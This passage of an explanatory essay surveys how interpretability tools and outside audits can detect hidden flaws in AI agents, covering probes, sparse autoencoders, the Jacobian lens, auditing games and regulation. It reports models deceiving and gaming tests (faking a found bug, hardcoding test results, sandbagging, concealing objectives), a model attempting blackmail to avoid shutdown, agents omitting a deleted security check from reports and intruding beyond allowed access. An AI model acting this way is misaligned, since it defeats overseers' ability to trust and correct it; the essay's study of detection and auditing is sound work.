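At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations, which anyone who runs the model can record. Activations can carry information that never appears in the model's written output, such as the likelihood that someone is testing it. They matter more with models like GPT-6 Astra, which need less written reasoning.

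Suppose the shop owner's agent had information that the security check it deleted was not a duplicate. Its activations might show this even though its report left it out. But if the agent made a mistake, its activations might look normal, and strangers could still read her customers' orders. Internal evidence is therefore much better for judging an agent's intentions than for judging the outcomes of its actions.

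The shop owner couldn't inspect the model's activations herself anyway, because providers of closed models don't share them with customers. She depends on the provider's staff or on outsiders the provider lets in. Open-weight models are again the exception.

### Turning activations into something readable

A probe is a simple detector for one property that researchers choose in advance. They might build a probe for lying like this:

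1. They collect 1,000 answers in which the model told the truth and 1,000 in which it lied because they had instructed it to.
2. They run the model on each answer and save the activations from one layer, perhaps 5,000 numbers.
3. They fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum comes out high for lies and low for true answers.
4. They test the weights on answers they had set aside, and choose a threshold.
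5. During a real run, software computes the sum at each token and raises an alert if it exceeds the threshold.

A weighted sum takes almost no compute, so a developer can run probes on everything a model produces. The lightweight detectors that OpenAI now runs on every token also read activations. But a probe detects only what somebody thought to look for. This probe may have learned to detect instructions to lie, and an agent that deceives on its own initiative has received no such instructions. The vault's owner had the same problem when she trained a reporter on cases where people knew the right answer.

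A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to describe activations as combinations of features:

1. Researchers record activations while the model reads a large and varied collection of text.
2. They train the network to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In symbols, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where a is the activation, each d is a direction and nearly all the f values are zero. Training penalises poor rebuilding and the use of too many directions.
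3. For each direction, or feature, they collect the passages where its f value is highest. A person or a language model reads these and writes a label, such as "criticism of government".
4. When they examine a new run, they list the features active at each token and search the labels.

An auditor can find something this way without guessing it beforehand. But training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, and each label is only a guess about what its passages have in common.

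Newer tools describe a model's activations in sentences. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder uses one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but the observer is again reading text that a model wrote.

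### Searching for a planted secret

Researchers can test these tools by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone else to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, had biases, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers that recommended bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

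Marks and colleagues then had four teams investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it, to see whether access to its answers or its internals would be enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. The original study also used prompting tricks that need no internal access, such as having the model write the user's next message, so the number of successful teams doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed.

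Sheshadri and colleagues tried to measure that contribution. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and hardcoding the expected results of tests. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

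An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows the average change in its success rate when it also had one of five internal tools.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
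|---|---|---|
| Documents that described it | 6.7 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations that demonstrated it | Changed by less than 1 point | 3.8 points lower |

The best tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It had a helper model write many pieces of text for the target to continue.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when a helper model forced the target to begin its answers with chosen words.

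An agent can also fail to recognise the right clue when a tool displays it. For a model that hardcoded test results, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Some participants in the silent-defect experiment made the same kind of mistake.

Another internal tool, which shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent followed these leads.

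Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same readouts. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between what a tool shows and what an agent infers from it to narrow. Even so, their results give reason not to judge a tool by whether its output contains the evidence.

The case for internal methods is stronger when a model doesn't explain its decisions honestly. *Pando* (2026) tested small models that followed a hidden decision rule, such as one for whether to buy a car. Some models explained their decisions faithfully, some gave misleading explanations and some gave none. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every internal method. Internal access helped only when the readout isolated the features that mattered to the decision. An observer deciding whether to look inside a model usually doesn't know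 whether its explanations are faithful.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Questioning failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model well. Probes were more promising, but the first team had instilled behaviours that could mislead the probes. Brief further training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the models' full performance, but it required someone to know what a correct answer looked like.

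### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which presents a cheaper way to read activations, the Jacobian lens. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts:

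J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

They read a new activation by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's last step for choosing a token. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The researchers conclude that models have a small set of internal representations that they can report, hold in mind on request and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the human brain. People can access a plan for where to shop, but not the processes that control their breathing.

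In one internal session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180.

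This is better evidence than a readout alone, because changing the representations changed what the model did. It also gives auditors reason for caution about clean test results, since some of the good behaviour depended on the model detecting that it was being tested.

The researchers also applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew the objective when they chose to count these two words. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". They would have been a useful lead, but far from enough to identify specifics such as chocolate and bottled water.

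Anthropic's researchers don't claim that the lens is enough for monitoring. A well-practised bad habit might run automatically and never appear in it. The lens can also miss a plan whose main idea has no single-token name, and some of its word lists make no sense to the people reading them.

### Whether seeing the workings helps people

People still have to interpret a readout, and showing them how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model.

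In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online priced apartments in New York. Everyone except a comparison group with no model saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the formula behind the predictions, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula used either only these two features or eight.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, most participants would have done better if they had followed the model.

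The important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because the two additional bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003), even though the formula contained the source of the mistake. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, those who saw the formula again made worse estimates, and people with no model did best.

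| Experiment | People | What was different | Were people who saw the formula worse at correcting a large mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to those in the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before meeting the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

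Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people, who then did not notice that the apartment was odd. The fourth experiment supports this, since a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed the difference. The third is harder to interpret. People may have noticed the odd apartment while making their own estimates, or making those estimates may have kept them from being swayed by the model's.

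The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and experts might do better. But the formula they saw was short and described the model completely. A readout from a language model is partial and may be wrong, so it is harder for an observer to judge.

The experiment with Microsoft's browser agent later produced a similar result for traces. Both studies tested people. Many recent tests of internal methods, including AuditBench, use an AI agent instead, because human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. These tests measure what an agent can learn from a readout, but they don't show whether a shop owner, or even a safety engineer, would catch more errors with it.

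The warning about odd apartments suggests that using a probe to flag one entry in a trace, with a reason, might help a reviewer more than showing every active feature. In the experiment, though, the researchers already knew which apartments were odd.

### Testing a readout on known flaws

A sceptic could say that interpretability only gives the observer another display to judge. If the shop owner can't tell whether a deleted line is safe, a list of active features won't help her. She would also have to trust whoever labelled the features.

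But people can have good reason to rely on a readout they don't understand. Someone who knows no chemistry can reasonably trust a home pregnancy test because others have tried it on many people who they knew were or weren't pregnant. Developers can likewise measure a probe's d and f on models with planted flaws and on sound ones. A user then needs to know only the two rates and whether her case resembles those tested.

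High reliability is hard to establish this way. A tool that found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours could still have a true detection rate as low as 81%, since a tool with that rate has about a 5% chance of finding 14 in a row. As with an agent's track record, showing a rate above 99% would take about 300 independent successes in a row. This calculation also assumes that the flaws people worry about resemble the planted ones.

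Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal representations. A flaw that arose gradually in ordinary training might be more diffuse and so harder to find.

Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models from two published collections and found that planting had damaged many of them. In a sample from *Pando*, the models scored 85.7% as well as the original model in conversation. On a measure of how natural their reasoning looked, they scored 46.7%. In the other collection, a simple readout of internal states recovered the planted behaviour better from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The correlation comes from only 19 models, but it means a tool's score depends partly on how the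 test was built.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for looking inside models on odd behaviour that arose by itself, mostly in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, gave the range of a function's return values in a short piece of code as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", errors fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

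The researchers collected many such cases and gave them to a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8. For each case, the predictor read the transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some versions, it could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder.

None of the three tools made the predictor more accurate. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. The readouts changed the predictor's answers, but they misled it or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel out the cases where they helped. They usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever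 linked them. When the change mattered, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

This is the most direct evidence that success on planted flaws doesn't carry over to unplanted ones, because all three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. But the task also differed, since the predictor already knew about the odd behaviour and had to work out its cause, whereas an auditor often has to discover that something is wrong. A probe for deception might still work on deception that nobody planted.

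Karvonen and colleagues got the right answers by editing the prompt and running the model again. Fully investigating one behaviour cost about $1 to $2, and the results are easy to read. Someone with access to a model can often learn more from such an experiment than from a readout, though it is harder to rerun an agent that has already deleted files or spent money.

Another problem is that sentences from a natural-language autoencoder can be specific and false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring model could pick out the true description of an activation. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than fluent copies of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The study attributes this to training, which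 rewards descriptions that distinguish one activation from another but doesn't require every claim in them to be true. A reader could therefore get a description that clearly belongs to the right moment in a run and still be unable to tell which details to believe.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests from auditing tasks, such as catching a silent fabrication or detecting that a hint had misled a model. They let the autoencoder use activations from several layers and positions, and made other changes that reduced its false claims. Its results on the auditing tasks improved. Every test score rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them, so a developer can't assume that more training makes the autoencoder's readouts more reliable.

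Researchers can also compare readouts with one another, although agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer. Anthropic's researchers gave an auditing agent the Jacobian lens and asked it to assess 18 claims about what was happening inside Claude Opus 4.6. It did about as well as an agent with a natural-language autoencoder in four of six cases. But the answers used for scoring came from an earlier study that had used the same kind of autoencoder, which the researchers acknowledge may be unreliable. If both tools made the same mistake, it would be scored as a correct answer.

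Anthropic's researchers nevertheless think the lens could be highly useful for monitoring, because it takes little enough compute to flag transcripts for review on a large scale. They also think further work might let people depend on it more. The doubts raised by Karvonen and colleagues, and by the test with false descriptions, matter less for flagging transcripts than for clearing an agent. If the lens shows "fake" while an agent is reporting a bug, a reviewer can check whether the bug is real. But she learns little when the lens shows nothing unusual, because nobody has measured how often it misses flaws that no one planted.

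Developers could also weaken a readout by training on it, as they can with written reasoning. Training can already change what the lens displays. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more common in its readouts even when nobody interrupted it. Its dishonesty score on a test of whether it would admit to a fabricated bug also fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for those words. In this case the words reflected a real change in behaviour, which the researchers could confirm because they had measured the behaviour separately.

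## Relying on auditors, regulators and legal duties

The shop owner can't judge her agent's trace, and a list of words active inside its model wouldn't help her much. She has never inspected a bus's brakes or her bank's accounts either, but she relies on people who can judge them and who answer to somebody other than the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar arrangement for the developers of the most capable AI systems. They argue that transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An auditor would see the secret details and publish conclusions that outsiders could use.

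### What the auditor needs

Someone who judges a record on the public's behalf needs competence, access, independence and freedom to publish. An auditor without competence sees more than the shop owner but is no better able to judge it. An auditor without access can judge only what the company chooses to show. The outsiders who praised OpenAI for keeping graders away from its models' reasoning were experts, but they couldn't see the training records that would have shown they were wrong.

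Independence matters because an auditor who wants the company's next contract may describe a fault mildly or stop looking early. Auditors also need the freedom to publish what they find. If a finding stays inside the company, the company may still fix the fault, but the public can't tell that audit from one that found nothing wrong.

The public learns of a fault only if all these conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a developer has a serious fault, and there is a 60% chance that the auditor's access covers it. If it does, there is an 80% chance that she recognises the fault. If she recognises it, there is a 90% chance that she is willing to call it serious, and then a 90% chance that the finding appears in the published report. The public therefore learns of the fault with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 39%. This is d in the earlier formula, with the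 whole audit replacing the reader.

In an invented example, a reader starts out 80% confident that a developer has no serious fault, and the auditor never reports faults that aren't there. A clean report raises the reader's confidence to 87%. It would rise to 89% if the auditor were perfectly competent, or to 92% if the auditor instead had full access. If the company can suppress any finding it dislikes, the reader's confidence stays at 80%, however good the auditor is. Hiring more skilled auditors may therefore do less than giving the present ones more access.

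A layperson will struggle to judge an auditor's competence, for the reasons Goldman gives. The other conditions are facts about a contract: who paid the auditor, what the company let her see and who could edit her report. A layperson can understand these without technical knowledge if somebody discloses them.

### Audits that check the paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published 1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. He argues that audits cannot fully meet these demands, and that they impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often causing unintended harm.

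According to a summary of this research for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, value-for-money audits, for example, were supposed to examine outcomes and whether policies worked, but tended to examine measurable outputs and cost-efficiency. Organisations also created more and more performance measures to give auditors and inspectors something to inspect.

An auditor who can't tell whether the work is good can still check whether the organisation has a procedure for checking it, and whether staff filled in the forms. Similarly, an auditor of AI agents might confirm that a company logs every run, that someone on call answers each alert, and that it has a written policy on what to do next. OpenAI's responders might have passed much of such an audit on 27 June, when they traced an alert to its source but let the run continue.

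Power's argument describes a tendency, and he has since qualified it. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) recounts that critics asked what mechanism makes the effects of auditing persist and change. He answered with a model of how producing the audit trail, the chain of records that an auditor follows, shapes an organisation. Power (2019) presents that model in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* and concludes that auditing doesn't inherently undermine what an organisation values and may even enhance it.

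Evidence from other industries is mixed. Brundage and colleagues attribute aviation's strong safety record to several safeguards that back one another up, including advance approval of designs and mandatory incident reporting. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. In penetration testing, a company hires people to break into its systems by looking for unexpected weaknesses and chaining small ones together. A successful break-in is hard to dispute with paperwork.

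Financial auditing has a more mixed record. It shows that outsiders can examine very sensitive information under professional rules. But Enron and Wirecard collapsed after audits failed to stop their frauds, and Brundage and colleagues blame auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Conflicts of interest and a focus on procedure have persisted after reforms. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, which auditors do not claim.

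Penetration testers are also paid by the companies whose systems they try to break into, but they still find faults, probably because those companies usually want to know their weaknesses. A company that needs a certificate to show investors has less reason to want a thorough search. Audits of AI developers would serve both purposes, so they could be thorough or superficial.

Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models before release, and that the developers then addressed them. The institutes tested the systems themselves, which is the best protection against the drift Power describes. As of December 2025, though, most outside assessments covered what models could do, and few covered how companies make decisions. Companies didn't always name their evaluators.

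### How much access is enough

Most outside evaluators of AI systems can send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this with deeper kinds of access. The last column applies the paper's scheme to the shop owner's coding agent.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could learn about the agent |
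|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Whether it deletes security checks in test shops |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each token | How close it came to keeping the check |
| White-box | Sees all weights and activations, and can retrain the model | Whether a little retraining brings out behaviour that testing missed |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results | Whether training rewarded speed and ignored security |

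Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for auditors. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access lets auditors use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is more efficient than trial and error.

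In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working auditor, disagrees with all of this. She argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who fix it should find out why. An auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have a reason to look only for repairable problems. She uses all the historical data she can get, rather than invented test inputs, to see how a system treated actual people. If the system consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination, she doesn't care how it reasons.

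Auditors can check many AI systems without understanding how they reason. For example, if an agent screens job applicants, an auditor with a few years of its decisions and the applicants' details could compare rejection rates between groups of applicants. This is an outcome audit, and it uses data from real use.

But her method works only if failures are common enough to appear in the data and visible enough for someone to label. An auditor who queried one model at a time would probably not have reproduced the attack on Hugging Face, and the cases recorded before the attack would have contained nothing like it.

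A black-box audit can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. A black-box auditor would have recorded only the good behaviour. This undermines another argument for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that AI systems suit such audits because anyone can query them repeatedly, and that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Its more modest claim, that auditors should have at least black-box access, is sensible.

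White-box access might have revealed the problem, but the experiments with unplanted flaws showed that the tools for using it are unreliable. For now, outside-the-box access may well be the most valuable addition. OpenAI's training records, for instance, revealed the accidental grading, which questioning would not have shown, and reading such records takes only ordinary engineering skill.

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure on a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in secure rooms under threat of legal penalties. Whatever the arrangement, they want auditors to disclose what access they had and what methods they used, because nobody can interpret the results otherwise.

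### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use these differences to define a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). For each level, they state how much confidence an audit at that level can justify and what it could still have missed.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
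| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some internals, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
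| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several separate teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident logs throughout | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal appeared in January 2026. It projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of that year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest.

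At the lowest level, auditors largely accept the company's statements as true, so they can catch an honest mistake but probably not a lie. A customer who reads "independently audited" on a vendor's website would need to know the audit's level to tell whether the audit addresses her concern.

An audit can also be right about what it examined and still mislead, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, which an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have examined. The error also arises when a company changes its system after the audit. A new tool, a looser filter or a different model can make the findings obsolete within days. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire automatically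 when those conditions change.

Someone must also check the auditors. The proposal includes an accreditation scheme and a supervisory body that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay them. The proposal leaves most of the auditing to private organisations because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would set standards and punish negligent auditors.

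With a supervisory body, more people would have to fail, or collude, before a bad audit went unnoticed, but the shop owner would still have to trust that body without being able to judge it. The case for the scheme still rests mostly on comparisons with other industries, and nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions helped write the proposal, and these organisations could expect more work if developers adopted it.

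### The terms of METR's investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how these conditions apply in practice when a company invites the examiners itself. METR published the terms with its findings, so readers can check them.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July 2026. This excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why they said they did it. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR concluded that it had, because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. That conclusion is well supported,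 and it also moves some of the blame from the model to the test.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.

They read raw chains of thought and talked at some length with nine of OpenAI's researchers. But they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each set of data. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's word that the gap contained no critical steps. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, this dependence on the company's statements is typical of AAL-1, though the transcripts went beyond what most evaluators see.

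OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained. It also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and METR made some changes in response. In return, METR could say at the top of the report whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that none was important to its conclusions except those it points out.

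METR took no fee, so OpenAI couldn't pay it more for a favourable view or withhold payment after an unfavourable one. METR did accept the computing credits it needed for the analysis. It says that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions.

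Critics argue that such an investigation shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI chose the period, had to agree to the questions, could strike out text and can decline to invite the same people next time. Some thought METR should have demanded a longer period, or withdrawn, once it was clear that agents had been coordinating before the main events. Others objected that, without the main model, the investigators couldn't change the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changed. The critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates an air crash whether or not the airline wants it to.

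METR's reply is largely in the report itself. METR lists what was out of scope and makes no claims about it. It also notes that OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR thinks that bringing in outsiders voluntarily sets a good precedent, which harsher terms might prevent.

Both sides have a point, because METR was free to disagree with OpenAI on the questions it answered but not to choose those questions. It contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive, and its check on the first set of transcripts showed how incomplete they were. For a fault outside the agreed scope, however, d is zero, so METR's silence about OpenAI's safeguards is no evidence that they worked. Brundage and colleagues want to adopt a rule from financial auditing for this situation. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor reports this and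 counts it against the company.

No investigator who comes by invitation can force a company to widen the scope. That takes a law.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Four of its articles concern whether an observer can judge what a system does. Three apply to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and one applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

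| Article | Who must comply | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 13 | Provider | Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it properly. Instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the logs |
| 14 | Provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively: understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it |
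| 26 | Deployer | Oversight must go to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Logs must be kept for at least six months |

The Act therefore requires more than a log. Article 12 requires that a record exists, Article 13 requires that the deployer can understand what the system produces, and Articles 14 and 26 require that someone is able to judge it and act. These requirements correspond fairly closely to the premises of the argument from a clean record. A company that gave an untrained manager a dashboard for its hiring agent would meet the logging requirement but not the one for competence.

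The word "necessary" is the weak point, because the Act doesn't say how competent an overseer must be or how to measure competence. A deployer could plausibly call all the advanced programmers in the silent-defect experiment competent, yet even they missed many defects. A company might send its managers on a half-day course and file the certificates, as Power would predict. An auditor or regulator who wanted better evidence could ask the company to plant known errors in the agent's work and report how many its overseers catch.

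Six months of logs may also be too short to reveal the hiring agent's bias, which becomes visible only over several years. Most everyday agents aren't high-risk under the Act, so these articles wouldn't help the museum visitor or the shop owner. Even for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own compliance before it sells the system, with no outside body involved.

The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, a European company that cites its logs as a reason for trust has no duty under Article 26 to show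 that anyone competent reads them.

### American rules and voluntary pledges

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, and California has taken up the idea of a registry of auditors. Annual audits would settle who decides whether an audit takes place, which was the main weakness of METR's position. But the audited systems change within weeks, so the findings would need the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues recommend. A registry would help customers check an auditor's credentials, but they would learn less from it about the auditor's access or who could edit the report, unless registration required disclosing both.

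State laws also cover some risks more fully than others. Brundage and colleagues compared their own list of risks with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws fully cover information security, such as the theft of a model. They only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems. Most mistakes and unauthorised actions by agents count as unintended behaviour.

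The main commitment at the federal level is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

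The accord's external auditor could be valuable or nearly worthless, depending on the conditions METR had to negotiate. If each company chooses its auditor, defines the questions and approves the text, a clean report will give the public little evidence. If the auditor can investigate a problem as far as she needs to and publish what she finds, the lack of legal force matters less, because a company that dismissed her would have to do so in public.

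Two developers have also promised to give outside evaluators closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing such evaluators within AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Either company can change or withdraw its pledge.

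METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack had ended, a delay that embedded evaluators could avoid. An evaluator already working at OpenAI on 27 June might have heard about the network scan and asked why the run was continuing. She would also have had more time to learn how the company's tests worked than the visiting investigators, who had six days. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and the company controls their access to its offices and systems. An evaluator who thought the run should stop would still have needed the authority to stop it, or permission to tell someone outside who could.

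## Records used after the fact, and work built to be checked

Most agents will never have an evaluator working beside them, and nobody will read most of their records. The records may still be worth keeping, because people who couldn't judge a record in advance can often search it once they know something has gone wrong.

Suppose a customer phones the shop owner to complain that a stranger has read her order. When the agent finished its work, the owner had no way to tell whether anything it had done was wrong. Now she needs to know which change lets one customer open another's order. A programmer can search the record for changes to the order page and probably find the deleted line within minutes.

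She could even find it without a programmer. Suppose the agent made 2,000 changes this year, and her software kept a copy of the shop after each one. She tries her test with two customer accounts on the copy from halfway through. If one customer can open the other's order, the fault arose in the first 1,000 changes. Otherwise, it arose in the last 1,000. She then repeats the test halfway through the remaining changes, a method programmers call bisection. Each test halves the number of changes that could be the cause, so 11 tests are enough, since 2^11 is 2,048. If the fault stayed in place once it had appeared, she will have found the change that caused it, even though she can't read that change.

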